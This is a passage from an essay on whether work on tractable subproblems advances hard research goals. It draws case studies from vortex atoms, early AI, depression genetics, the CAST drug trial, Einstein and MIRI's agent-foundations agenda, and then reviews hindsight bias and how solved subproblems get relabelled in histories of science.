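Kelvin himself saw the gap, telling an audience at the Royal Institution in 1881 that the theory was "a dream" until it could explain gravity, electricity, magnetism, chemical affinity and inertia. James Clerk Maxwell admired the theory because it had no adjustable parts, but by 1873 he was wondering whether "the multiplication of symbols" had stopped the development of ideas. Supporters could always answer that the mathematics was too immature for a fair test. Tait thought that analysing a single collision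 between two rings, in the general case, might occupy Europe's best mathematicians for two or three generations. New theorems kept appearing, so the field looked active, but very few of them concerned a measurable property of matter.

Kelvin's hypothesis was about as bold as physics gets, but people spent the next thirty years mainly on the mathematics of ideal fluids, and they chose their problems largely because they could solve them. That makes the programme an example of tractable work, even if a defender of such work might class it with the head-on attempts.

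### Programs for toy worlds

A century later, the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT set out to understand the principles of intelligence. Its leaders, Minsky and Papert, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972) that they were studying these principles mainly in two small worlds, children's stories and a table of toy blocks.

Some of the programs were impressive. Thomas Evans's 1964 program solved the geometric puzzles in intelligence tests about as well as fifteen-year-olds did. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from around 1970, obeyed typed English instructions about blocks. Winograd (1973) complained that earlier programs had dealt almost entirely with single sentences, whereas people always speak in some setting. SHRDLU did handle sentences in a setting, though a tiny one. *Winograd's SHRDLU*, a short account of the program, lists among the program's aims a better understanding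 of what intelligence is and how to put it into computers.

Minsky and Papert acknowledged that Evans's program solved only one kind of puzzle and did not improve with experience. But they argued that a working theory of analogy was "a necessary and important step", because analogy is a vital part of thinking.

*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) describes a plan to make the toy worlds gradually more realistic and combine them until they approached the real one. Nobody managed this, and the Dreyfus brothers, a philosopher and an engineer, argue that it was impossible. In their view, the world of business or of the theatre makes sense only to someone who already understands ordinary human life. Programmers had designed the blocks world to leave ordinary life out, so combining several such worlds would not supply that understanding. By the mid-1970s the field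 had to face the problem of common sense directly, and a decade later it had made very little progress. Minsky had predicted that most of the problem of artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. About five years after making that prediction, he told a reporter that it was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. Winograd lost faith in AI and began teaching the philosopher Martin Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford.

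Some techniques outlived the plan. David Waltz's method for interpreting drawings of blocks rules out any reading of a line that conflicts with its neighbours. The methods computers now use for timetabling and similar problems descend partly from it.

AI researchers had many warnings. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel described the "first-step fallacy", a phrase that Hubert Dreyfus later made well known. The fallacy is to treat an early success as a sign that the final success will follow, as though the remaining steps were all of the same kind as the first. Dreyfus liked to compare AI researchers with someone who claims that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

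This is a real fallacy, but knowing about it does not tell anyone which first steps lead nowhere. The Wright brothers' first powered flight lasted twelve seconds, and a sceptic could have dismissed it as a first step that led nowhere. Dreyfus's warning about toy worlds was more useful than the general warning because he gave a specific reason why the later steps would differ from the first, which was that toy worlds lack the background of everyday life.

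Papert rejected Dreyfus's criticisms in a long memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). A chess program had recently beaten Dreyfus, and the memo's section "Computers Can't Play Chess" has a subsection called "Nor Can Dreyfus". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Dreyfus's catalogue of failed boasts was becoming irrelevant, since the field had given up "frontal assaults" and was now patiently accumulating know-how. The reviewer saw this turn to tractable work as a sign that the field had matured.

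John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, accepted the Dreyfus brothers' history as roughly correct. But in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986), he added that they had left out his own 1958 programme on common sense, which had seemed difficult to him from the start.

### Genes for depression

Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in people's liability to depression. From the early 1990s researchers tried to find the genes responsible. They could not yet scan the whole genome cheaply, so they picked candidate genes that seemed likely on biological grounds and tested one or two variants in each. Their favourite was a stretch of repeated DNA that helps to control the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on. Serotonin was one of the main suspected causes of depression, so the choice made scientific sense. It was also convenient,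 like looking for lost keys under a streetlight, because the variant is common and large enough to measure fairly easily.

By the usual measures the field did very well, with thousands of published studies, many reporting statistically significant results. When others tried to replicate the early findings and got inconsistent results, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues suggested in 2003 that the serotonin variant mattered mainly for people who had been through stressful events. By 2018 more than 8,000 publications had cited their paper. Other researchers proposed that earlier studies had tested the wrong variants within the right genes.

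Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested all three ideas together. They searched the literature from 1991 to 2016 and found 18 genes that at least ten depression studies had examined. For 16 of these, they identified one variant that most of the studies had focused on. They preregistered their main analysis plan and used data on 621,214 people, most of them from the UK Biobank and a large psychiatric consortium. They looked at eight measures of depression, such as lifetime diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes, and five measures of adversity, including childhood abuse and poverty. Their significance threshold was lenient because it corrected for the number of variants but not for the many ways they tested each one.

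Even so, only one variant showed an effect of its own. Each copy lowered the score for current severity by less than 2%, and a study would need over 100,000 people to detect an effect that small reliably. None of the variants interacted significantly with any kind of adversity. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely related to depression than other genes were. One of them, *DRD2*, showed an association in the consortium's data, but not in the Biobank's.

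Defenders of candidate genes had often said that very large studies measure depression and stress too crudely to find these effects. Border and colleagues answered that childhood trauma raised the odds of a depression diagnosis by about 66% in the same data, so the measures were good enough to pick up a known cause. They also simulated a study in which a coin toss decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reported traumas. A sample of this size would still almost certainly have detected any effect large enough for the older, smaller studies to detect.

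The vortex theorists had at least proved true theorems, whereas most of the measured progress here was wrong. Warnings had appeared by the early 2000s, and a 2011 review of 103 studies of genes and environments found significant results in 96% of first reports but only 27% of replication attempts. The replications that found nothing had used larger samples than those that found something. The median study had 345 participants, but reliably detecting the strongest single variant in a later genome-wide scan would take about 34,100.

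Border and colleagues write that these genes were "defensible targets" given what people knew in the 1990s. Depression is still heritable, and Matthew Keller, their senior author, explains in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that a great many variants each contribute a minuscule amount. Researchers now look for these variants with genome-wide scans, which do not depend on guessing the right gene. Apart from the lesson about sample size, little of the older work has held up.

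Researchers also still look for interactions in small samples. *A genetic study of immunity in depression and interactions with childhood maltreatment* (2026) identified 416 immune-related genes that seemed to interact with sexual abuse in a sample of 749 people. In a second sample of 509, only 34 of those genes (8%) passed the ordinary 5% significance threshold, and about 5% would pass by chance alone.

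### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra, early beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1970s and 1980s, cardiologists hoped to prevent some of these deaths by using drugs to suppress the extra beats. A portable recorder can count the beats in a day, whereas counting deaths takes many patients and a long time. In a pilot study of about 500 patients, encainide and flecainide each suppressed the extra beats in roughly four out of five patients.

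The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute then sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. Every patient first tried the drugs, and only those in whom a drug suppressed the extra beats entered the main comparison, so the tractable subproblem was already solved for all of them. The investigators randomly assigned 755 of these patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, accounted for 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

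The most likely explanation is that the extra beats are mostly a sign of a damaged heart, so suppressing them did not repair the damage. In damaged muscle, these drugs can also cause a fatal rhythm. The trial's monitors stopped this comparison in 1989. The investigators kept testing a third drug, moricizine, until 1991, when they stopped because more patients were dying in the first two weeks of treatment. Doctors still prescribe flecainide for some rhythm disorders in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. The trial left a lasting distrust in medicine of surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about.

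Some people had doubted the link beforehand. In 1983 Curt Furberg reviewed the randomised trials of earlier drugs of this type and found no evidence that they reduced deaths after a heart attack. Cardiologists also knew that such drugs could cause arrhythmias in some patients. The institute probably would not have funded the trial if it had considered the matter settled. But many doctors were confident enough to think it unethical to give patients a placebo, and the original plan used a one-sided statistical test, which was designed to detect benefit but not harm.

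CAST is the most uncomfortable of the four cases for a defender of tractable work, because success on the subproblem made the target problem worse, whereas the vortex theorists only wasted some effort.

### Einstein's unified field theory

Albert Einstein's later work is an awkward case for critics of tractable work, because few people have worked more directly on what they took to be the hard central problem of their subject. From the early 1920s until he died in 1955, he looked for a single set of equations that would cover both gravity and electromagnetism. He hoped that particles would be solutions of these equations and that the behaviour described by quantum theory would follow from them too.

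Einstein did have results, in the sense that he kept producing theories. In 1928 he proposed one based on "distant parallelism", a way of comparing directions at widely separated points in space, and it made the newspapers. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli bet him that he would give it up within a year. Einstein took a little longer, but in January 1932 he wrote to Pauli, conceding that Pauli had been right and calling him a rascal. Pauli joked in print that Einstein's tenacity guaranteed physics about one such theory a year, and that Einstein regarded each one for a while as the definitive solution.

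None of Einstein's attempts worked, and physicists still have no accepted theory that unites gravity with the other forces. His goal also became outdated in the 1930s, when physicists recognised two further forces, acting inside the atomic nucleus, that his programme had no place for. In the 1960s physicists united electromagnetism with one of these nuclear forces. They started from quantum theory, which Einstein had hoped to derive from something deeper. In 1935, as part of his search, he and Nathan Rosen tried to describe a particle as a bridge between two sheets of space, and physicists still study such bridges, now called wormholes.

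In 1949 Einstein wrote to Max Born that people generally regarded him as a petrified object, and that he did not much mind. He had some reason to be confident in his search for a unified field theory. General relativity had also taken him years of hard and rather lonely work, and Max Planck is said to have advised him against it because he would fail, and nobody would believe him if he succeeded. The two projects may have felt much the same to Einstein while he was working on them.

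### The first alignment agendas

The MIRI theorists who tried to go straight to the foundations of alignment had less time and fame than Einstein, who had three decades and was known worldwide. In 2014, Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out the institute's technical agenda, arguing that researchers would need a much better theory of what it means to reason and act well before anyone could justifiably trust a system more intelligent than people. Their list of open questions became known as agent foundations. How should an agent model a world that it is itself part of? In decision theory, how should it choose when others can predict its choice or run copies of it? How likely should it consider a mathematical statement that it has not yet proved? How can it trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and why would it let people correct it?

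MIRI made measurable progress on several of these. In 2014 a group connected with it showed how programs that can read each other's code may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by proving facts about one another. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. They proved, roughly, that no efficient strategy for betting at these probabilities can make unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares published a new decision theory.

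Nobody has yet turned these results into a way of aligning a powerful system, and the systems that arrived came from deep learning, not from a theory of ideal agents. In 2020 MIRI announced that a separate, mostly unpublished line of research begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that it would put policy and public communication first. Its agent foundations team left later that year. A few researchers elsewhere still work on agent foundations. The field also kept some of the vocabulary, especially "corrigibility", a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

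Outsiders had expressed doubts from early on. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 while publishing strong reservations about its research. The next year Daniel Dewey, who worked at the foundation, argued that a complete theory of how advanced AI reasons was unlikely to help much, because people would probably build such AI with machine learning and without that theory. He found approaches in which systems learn from people more promising. That same year, the foundation gave MIRI a much larger grant, $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had written a very favourable review of logical induction. The two judgments are compatible, because a result can be excellent mathematics and still do little to solve the problem that motivated it, as was true of many results about vortices.

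The harshest form of the criticism is that these researchers held on to their picture of the hard core for too long. Kwa's complaint about people who spend years on irrelevant or doomed work is aimed at this style of research in general. Yudkowsky had already answered part of it in a 2018 dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. He imagined people who want to reach the moon but have no theory of gravity, and who are working out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the earth for ever. They don't expect to travel by cannonball, but they study it because anyone who cannot solve such a simple case does not understand the problem well enough to steer a rocket. Similarly, MIRI worked on decision theory to stop being confused about what a good decision is, not because it expected future AI systems to run its theory.

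Defenders can add that only a handful of people ever did this work, and that MIRI gave up mainly because it thought time was running out. These are reasonable points, and they make MIRI's case weak evidence against head-on attempts. But supporters of almost any programme that has not yet delivered can make a similar argument, as supporters of the vortex atom did when they said their mathematics was immature.

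This may not have been a head-on attempt. Kwa's point about whom MIRI could hire suggests that tractability influenced this work too, and the cannonball is itself a simplified problem. MIRI differed in being convinced that the simplified problem still contained the hard core.

### What the warnings were worth

In each of the six cases, somebody saw the trouble before or while the programme stalled. But Planck's warning about general relativity was just as clear as Pauli's about distant parallelism, and it was wrong. To judge how much weight researchers should have given such warnings, one would also have to count the warnings about programmes that later succeeded, which a list of failures leaves out.

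Some warnings were better than others because they could be checked against evidence. Reynolds compared the theory with the speed of sound in a warm gas. The 2011 review compared first reports with attempts to repeat them. CAST counted deaths, and in less than two years it settled a question that cardiologists had argued about for much longer. General remarks about first steps or the multiplication of symbols could not settle anything. If Yudkowsky is right about the first dangerous try, alignment researchers cannot run a trial like CAST on their target problem.

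Whether a programme counts as stalled also depends on the date. A list like this one drawn up in 1975 would have had good reason to include artificial neural networks. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the connections between simple units, and announced that it was capable of original ideas. Perhaps a hundred groups experimented with such machines. Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) reported that the results were generally disappointing. The machines usually did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the problems became harder. The book also proved that no perceptron of reasonable size with a single layer of adjustable connections can tell whether a figure is all in one piece. Rosenblatt lost his funding, and by 1970, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, neural nets were dead as far as AI was concerned.

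The proofs in *Perceptrons* were correct, but they did not apply to networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert called the extension to such networks an important research problem, though their intuition was that it would prove "sterile". A few people kept working on neural networks, and every leading language model is now a network with many layers.

The Dreyfus brothers point out that critics at the time made much the same objection to neural networks as to toy-world programs like SHRDLU, which was that the methods solved easy problems and nobody had given a reason to think they would work on hard ones. The objection has held for about fifty years against toy worlds but held for about fifteen against neural networks. MIRI's agenda is now twelve years old, roughly the age of the perceptron when Minsky and Papert published their book on it.

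## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of past research

A historian writing about the perceptron in 1975 would have had most of the facts that a historian has now, except for what happened later. The 1975 historian would probably have focused on Minsky and Papert's proofs, while one writing today would focus on the few people who continued the research. Either could make the outcome they knew look like the natural result of what came before. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, often by giving people the same facts with different outcomes.

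In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) divide the bias into three parts. Memory distortion means misremembering one's own forecast as closer to the outcome than it was ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that events could not have gone otherwise ("it had to happen"). Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted them ("I knew it would happen"). A physicist may correctly remember betting against a theory and still feel that its success was inevitable.

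Researchers measure hindsight bias in two main ways. They can ask people for a forecast, wait for the outcome, and then ask them to recall what they forecast. They can also compare the judgments of people who don't know the outcome with those of people who know it but try to judge as if they didn't. The second method is closer to reading history, since readers seldom made a forecast.

### One war with four endings

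The research began with Baruch Fischhoff's doctoral thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, which he published as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). In his first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in November 1814. The passage included reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and their officers learned caution only after "sharp reverses".

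The students then gave a probability for each of four outcomes. One group read only the passage. The other four groups also read a final sentence saying how the war had ended, and each group read a different ending. The British had won, so three of these groups read a false ending.

| Outcome | Average probability from students who read no ending | Average probability from students who read that this was the ending |
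|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

These groups had only 20 students each, but Fischhoff ran the test six times, using other students and other stories (a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases). In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher average probability if they had read that it happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. Reading that an outcome happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. Very few students called the reported outcome certain.

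The ending also changed which facts seemed important. In one version, students rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Those who had read of a British victory rated the officers' hard-won caution 5.8 on average, compared with 4.1 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory and 4.3 among those who had read no ending. An early research result could easily seem more important if the programme later succeeded than if it failed. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained of historians "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

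Fischhoff next gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. They still rated that ending's probability 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who had not been given it. That difference was not significantly smaller than the earlier 10.8 points. For the Gurkha war, however, the average difference in this experiment was only about one point, and Fischhoff saw no reason for that except chance.

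A third experiment is the closest to judging past researchers. Another 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know what happened, had answered. Of the 94, those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not.

Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. They had also largely forgotten being surprised. Events they had originally called extremely unlikely happened more often than their forecasts implied, but almost none of the events they remembered calling unlikely had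 happened.

### Judging scientific results

Two years later, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* that people also tend to think they knew all along what a scientific experiment would show. Everyone read how an experiment worked, then some people learned the result while others considered the same result as a possibility. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) reports that those who learned the result found it less surprising and thought a repeat of the experiment was more likely to give the same result. When Slovic and Fischhoff asked people who knew the result to explain how the experiment could have come out the other way, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

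Munnich and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which Wong gave participants either the real findings of twelve studies of teaching methods or the opposite findings, with or without a reason for each. The findings seemed more obvious when a reason was given, and histories of successful research nearly always give one.

Munnich and colleagues expected to find both effects in two experiments, one with 112 online workers and one with 166 psychology students, but found little of either. The materials were four published studies, including one on early television watching and language delay. Online workers who did not know the results gave higher average surprise ratings for all four studies, but the difference was clearly significant for only one. Students who received both the result and an explanation were slightly more surprised on average than those who received neither, although the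 researchers had predicted the opposite.

Participants had to explain an alternative result before they rated anything, and the researchers suspect that this exercise removed the bias. They may be right, but every group did the exercise, so the experiments cannot show whether it removed the bias or the bias was weak to begin with.

### How large the effect is

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more probable. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39, where *d* is the difference between the average answers of people who knew the outcome and people who didn't, divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds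 to a *d* of about 0.35 when the groups are equal in size, so the two analyses found similar effects.

If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't know it. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories, which judgments about past research resemble more closely.

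Attempts to repeat the original work have given very different results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60, larger than the average in either analysis. They also repeated an experiment from the 1977 paper with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research and keeps an atlas of replications, records only this second replication in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

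FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failed replications of the 1975 paper alongside Chen's successful one. The failures are a 2024 study by Pinto and *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 study repeated the second experiment from the 1975 paper with 431 people in Brazil. Participants gave similar judgments whether or not they knew the outcome, and the effect was only 0.12 in an exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons.

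The published average may also be too high. Of the 95 studies that Guilbault and colleagues combined, 83 had been published, and social scientists rarely wrote up null results from the TESS experiments. Hindsight bias is probably real, given how many studies support it, but it is modest on average, and nobody has fully explained why it is strong in some samples and nearly absent in others.

### "It was clear that this subproblem led to the goal"

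A scientist who writes this in a memoir may be reporting an old expectation, and may be misremembering it, as Nixon's forecasters misremembered theirs. A historian may mean that the subproblem was bound to lead to the goal, which is a judgment of inevitability. The defenders' argument depends on a different claim, that people working at the time had good reason to expect that it would. This is a judgment about what others could have foreseen, like the one in Fischhoff's third experiment.

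His results show roughly how much to correct for hindsight. If knowing the outcome doubles the odds people assign to it, a historian who feels that a subproblem must have looked 80% likely to succeed (odds of four to one) should lower that estimate to 67% (two to one). An estimate of 50% would fall to 33%, or to 22% under the strongest effect in his first experiment, which multiplied the odds by 3.5. Survivorship bias can require much larger corrections. On this evidence, hindsight alone would seldom make a subproblem that had looked hopeless seem like an obvious path.

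Hindsight bias could distort real histories more than it distorted judgments in Fischhoff's experiment. Fischhoff listed the four possible outcomes for his students, whereas a historian has to think of the subproblems that researchers might have chosen instead, and many of those have been forgotten. Roese and Vohs report that the bias grows with the time since the event and with the quality of the story. They also describe an experiment in which people watched or read about a sequence of events lasting less than a minute, repeatedly estimated the chance of a particular outcome, and later tried to reconstruct their estimates. Participants remembered the pattern well but placed each gain in confidence too early. The experiment did not test whether this happens over decades, but if it does, historians will tend to choose too early a date for when success became likely.

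The critics' historical examples need the same correction. In Fischhoff's experiments, people told that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely even when it hadn't, so the bias favours whichever outcome people believe. The claim that the vortex atom was clearly going to fail is as suspect as the claim that the debate on the foundations of mathematics was bound to produce computer science. Maxwell's doubts about the vortex atom look important today partly because the theory failed. If it had succeeded, a historian might have mentioned them only to show how bold Kelvin was.

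Hindsight bias may also depend on a person's role in the events. Some studies found less of it after bad outcomes and others found more. One explanation Roese and Vohs consider is that people who were in control protect themselves by saying nobody could have foreseen the failure, while bystanders flatter themselves by saying they foresaw it. If so, the leaders of a stalled programme and its critics will give opposite accounts of how visible the trouble was, and neither will be reliable.

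Still, learning from an outcome is sometimes reasonable. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who has seen four wars just like the British–Gurkha one, two of which the Gurkhas won. After hearing of another Gurkha victory, the judge should raise the estimate of the Gurkhas' chances in the next such war. Similarly, people today can learn from the origin of computer science that questions about proof and computation are closely related, but it does not follow that the mathematicians who argued about foundations had reason to expect computers. Someone may therefore use a past success as a clue about where to work now without claiming that anyone foresaw it.

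### Historians and other experts

Most of these experiments tested students or other members of the public, who read short summaries and had nothing at stake. A historian of science may spend years with letters and notebooks in which the uncertainty is still visible, so the effect cannot be assumed to be the same size for historians. The experiments still give some reason to doubt people who sincerely say that knowing the outcome did not affect their judgment, because Fischhoff's students failed to ignore the outcome even when asked to.

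The evidence on whether expertise reduces hindsight bias is mixed. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task. Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. In one careful experiment, baseball players swung real bats at a simulated ball, predicted where each hit would land, saw where it went, and then tried to recall their prediction. Experts misremembered less than novices.

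But these players learned the result of every swing immediately. Roese and Vohs argue that expertise protects people where feedback is frequent and clear, as in chess and weather forecasting, and that judges, stockbrokers and political experts lack such feedback. Scientists are closer to the political experts, because they may wait twenty years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Experts can also explain an outcome more easily than novices, and Roese and Vohs suggest that this could make them more confident that they foresaw it, even if they remember their forecasts better. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, a later report, Fischhoff writes that professional students of the past second-guess historical actors unfairly, as lay people do.

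### Remedies

Fischhoff's instruction to ignore the outcome barely reduced hindsight bias, and *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* reports that general warnings about the bias also have little effect. Fischhoff recommends arguing that what happened was not inevitable, which psychologists call considering the opposite.

Besides Slovic and Fischhoff's experiment, another tested clinicians, who considered several diagnoses for a patient and then learned which was correct. Those who first had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias than the others, though still some. Roese and Vohs conclude that this method is consistently effective, but they don't give an average figure for how much it reduces the bias. In Guilbault and colleagues' analysis, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find less of it than the other studies. That comparison combines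 all kinds of attempts and studies with different materials, so it is weaker evidence about this method than an experiment that tests it directly. It is still a reason not to expect much from debiasing in general.

Considering the opposite can also backfire. In a 2002 experiment that again used the Gurkha war, Sanna and colleagues asked people for either two or ten thoughts about how the war could have ended differently. Those asked for two found the other ending more likely, while those asked for ten found it less likely, apparently because they took the difficulty of coming up with ten as a sign that the ending was implausible. Roese and Vohs therefore advise stopping at two or three.

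They also warn that imagining a different outcome can increase the bias if it supplies a satisfying explanation for the real one. For example, the claim that perceptrons would have succeeded if only computers had been faster explains the failure so neatly that the failure may seem more inevitable than before. It would be safer to look for a way in which the work could have succeeded, or failed, on the machines of the time.

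Recording forecasts beforehand addresses memory distortion directly, because readers can check the original number instead of relying on memory. It doesn't stop them from thinking that the forecaster should have known better. Fischhoff suspected that arguing with oneself was not enough, and he suggested going back to records that preserve the original uncertainty, such as the messages that reached Pearl Harbor before the attack, or diaries from 1939 that record what Neville Chamberlain thought of Hitler. He also cites Douglas Freeman, the biographer of the American general Robert E. Lee, who tried to remain ignorant of later events while writing about any given period. Fischhoff considered this a little optimistic, since Freeman presumably already knew that Lee had surrendered at Appomattox.

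He does not measure how much original records reduce the bias, but they do allow claims about what people expected to be checked. The alignment dispute has left many such records, including Soares's essay and the replies to it. A later historian will be able to compare those expectations with what happened, if people still agree on what the target problem was.

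## How a solved subproblem comes to be called the real problem

Old records show what people expected of a line of research and what they meant at the time by "the problem". That meaning can change independently of the expectations. Thirty years later, a chemist might remember all her forecasts correctly but misdescribe what they were about. Relabelling is calling a subproblem the real problem only after work on it has succeeded. It can allow someone defending work on tractable subproblems to count a field as a success even though it missed its original target.

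A solved subproblem can come to be called the real problem without anyone lying. Suppose that researchers in a field share a goal and divide themselves among four subproblems. Three lead nowhere in particular. The fourth yields something useful, so other people build on it, and universities hire those people, who teach the subject to their students. Eventually someone writes a textbook with a brief history of the field, which explains how researchers struggled with the fourth subproblem until someone solved it. That history leaves out the original goal or reduces it to whatever the fourth subproblem delivered.

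Relabelling a solved subproblem as the real problem can greatly inflate a field's success rate. If a problem has four subproblems, each with an independent 10% chance of being solved, the chance that at least one is solved is about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). Relabelling counts all those cases as successes, even if the chance of solving the original problem was 2%. Even a historian who remembered every failed programme would make this error, because the relabelled programmes no longer look like failures.

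### Histories that start from the present

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that textbook writers routinely make earlier scientists seem to have been working on today's problems all along. He thought that a science sometimes replaces its whole framework of methods and questions, which he called a paradigm, and that people then have to rewrite its textbooks. The new books mention only the past work that readers can easily see as a contribution to the problems the science now studies. Kuhn thought there were good teaching reasons for writing textbooks this way.

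Sometimes the discoverer is the first to present the question he solved as the one he set out to answer. John Dalton left three contradictory accounts of how he arrived at his atomic theory of chemistry in the early nineteenth century. All three suggest that he had long been interested in the proportions in which substances combine. According to Kuhn, questions about these proportions seem to have occurred to Dalton only along with their answers, when his creative work was nearly complete. He had come to them from physics and meteorology. Isaac Newton credited Galileo with discovering how the constant force of gravity moves a falling body, although Galileo's discussion of falling bodies hardly mentions forces. Chemistry textbooks credit Robert Boyle with the modern definition of an element, but he presented it as a paraphrase of a traditional idea and used it to argue that there are no elements.

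According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Kuhn spent years interviewing the physicists behind quantum mechanics and found their accounts unreliable. A scientist's memoir is therefore weak evidence of what they were originally trying to do.

Relabelling can also hide the questions that a field has stopped asking. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his physics because it did not explain what causes bodies to attract each other, which they thought a theory of motion had to do. Once physicists accepted the theory, they stopped asking. Chemists before Antoine Lavoisier believed that metals are so much alike because they all contain a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry could not explain the likeness and discouraged chemists from trying to. Kuhn points out that both questions came back much later, and that general relativity arguably answered the one about attraction.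 But a list of solved problems drawn up in 1850 would have shown neither gap.

Political historians had noticed the general habit earlier. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Herbert Butterfield (1931) complained of historians who sided with Protestants and Whigs and tended "to praise revolutions provided they have been successful". Such a historian picks out the people of the sixteenth century whose ideas resemble modern ones, draws a line through them to modern liberty, and forgets that the line is "merely a mental trick of his". Butterfield instead saw the modern world as the result of a clash between parties, often a result that neither had wanted. Jardine (2003) notes that historians already had a clearer word, "anachronistic", for accounts that treat events in light of what came later.

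Butterfield also observed that specialists rarely make this mistake while they are deep in their own research, but tend to make it when they have to fit that research into a larger story. An essay on alignment that gives Copernicus one sentence has room only for the larger story, so it is prone to the same mistake.

A history of the bicycle that works backward from the modern design finds a neat line of ancestors but leaves out much of the variety in early machines. Starting in the late nineteenth century, as Asterisk recommends, turns up many odd designs and no single "bicycle problem" for the modern one to solve, because people wanted different things. Racing cyclists wanted big wheels for speed, elderly riders wanted to sit close to the ground, and women did not want their dresses to get caught.

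Kuhn says he chose his examples because they were familiar. The three cases below are also hand-picked, but each includes statements made before the success that can be compared with the later story.

### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel spent the summers of 1854 and 1855 checking that his varieties of garden pea bred true. He began crossing them in the spring of 1856 and published his results in 1866. Few people noticed them until 1900, when other botanists arrived at similar results. Within a few years the study of inheritance was called genetics, and Mendel, who had died in 1884, was considered its founder.

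Mendel's *Experiments on Plant Hybrids* (1866, in a 2016 translation) begins with the artificial fertilisation of ornamental plants to get new colours, rather than with inheritance in general. The same hybrid forms kept reappearing, which prompted Mendel to do further experiments "whose objective was to follow the development of hybrids in their progeny". He named several botanists who had devoted parts of their lives to this objective. One of them, Carl Friedrich von Gärtner, had written a large book on hybrids that Mendel owned and annotated. According to *Mendel and Darwin*, few topics of the period attracted more research than whether hybrids help to produce new species, and Darwin gave hybrids a chapter in the *Origin of Species*.

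In his 1979 article "Mendel No Mendelian?", the historian Robert Olby argued that Mendel was mainly concerned with the role of hybrids in the origin of species, and was interested in the laws of inheritance only where they bore on that question. Mendel also wrote the offspring of a hybrid pea as *A* + 2*Aa* + *a*, where a modern textbook has *AA* + 2*Aa* + *aa*. Olby thought the single letters suggested that Mendel did not have the modern idea of two hereditary elements for each trait.

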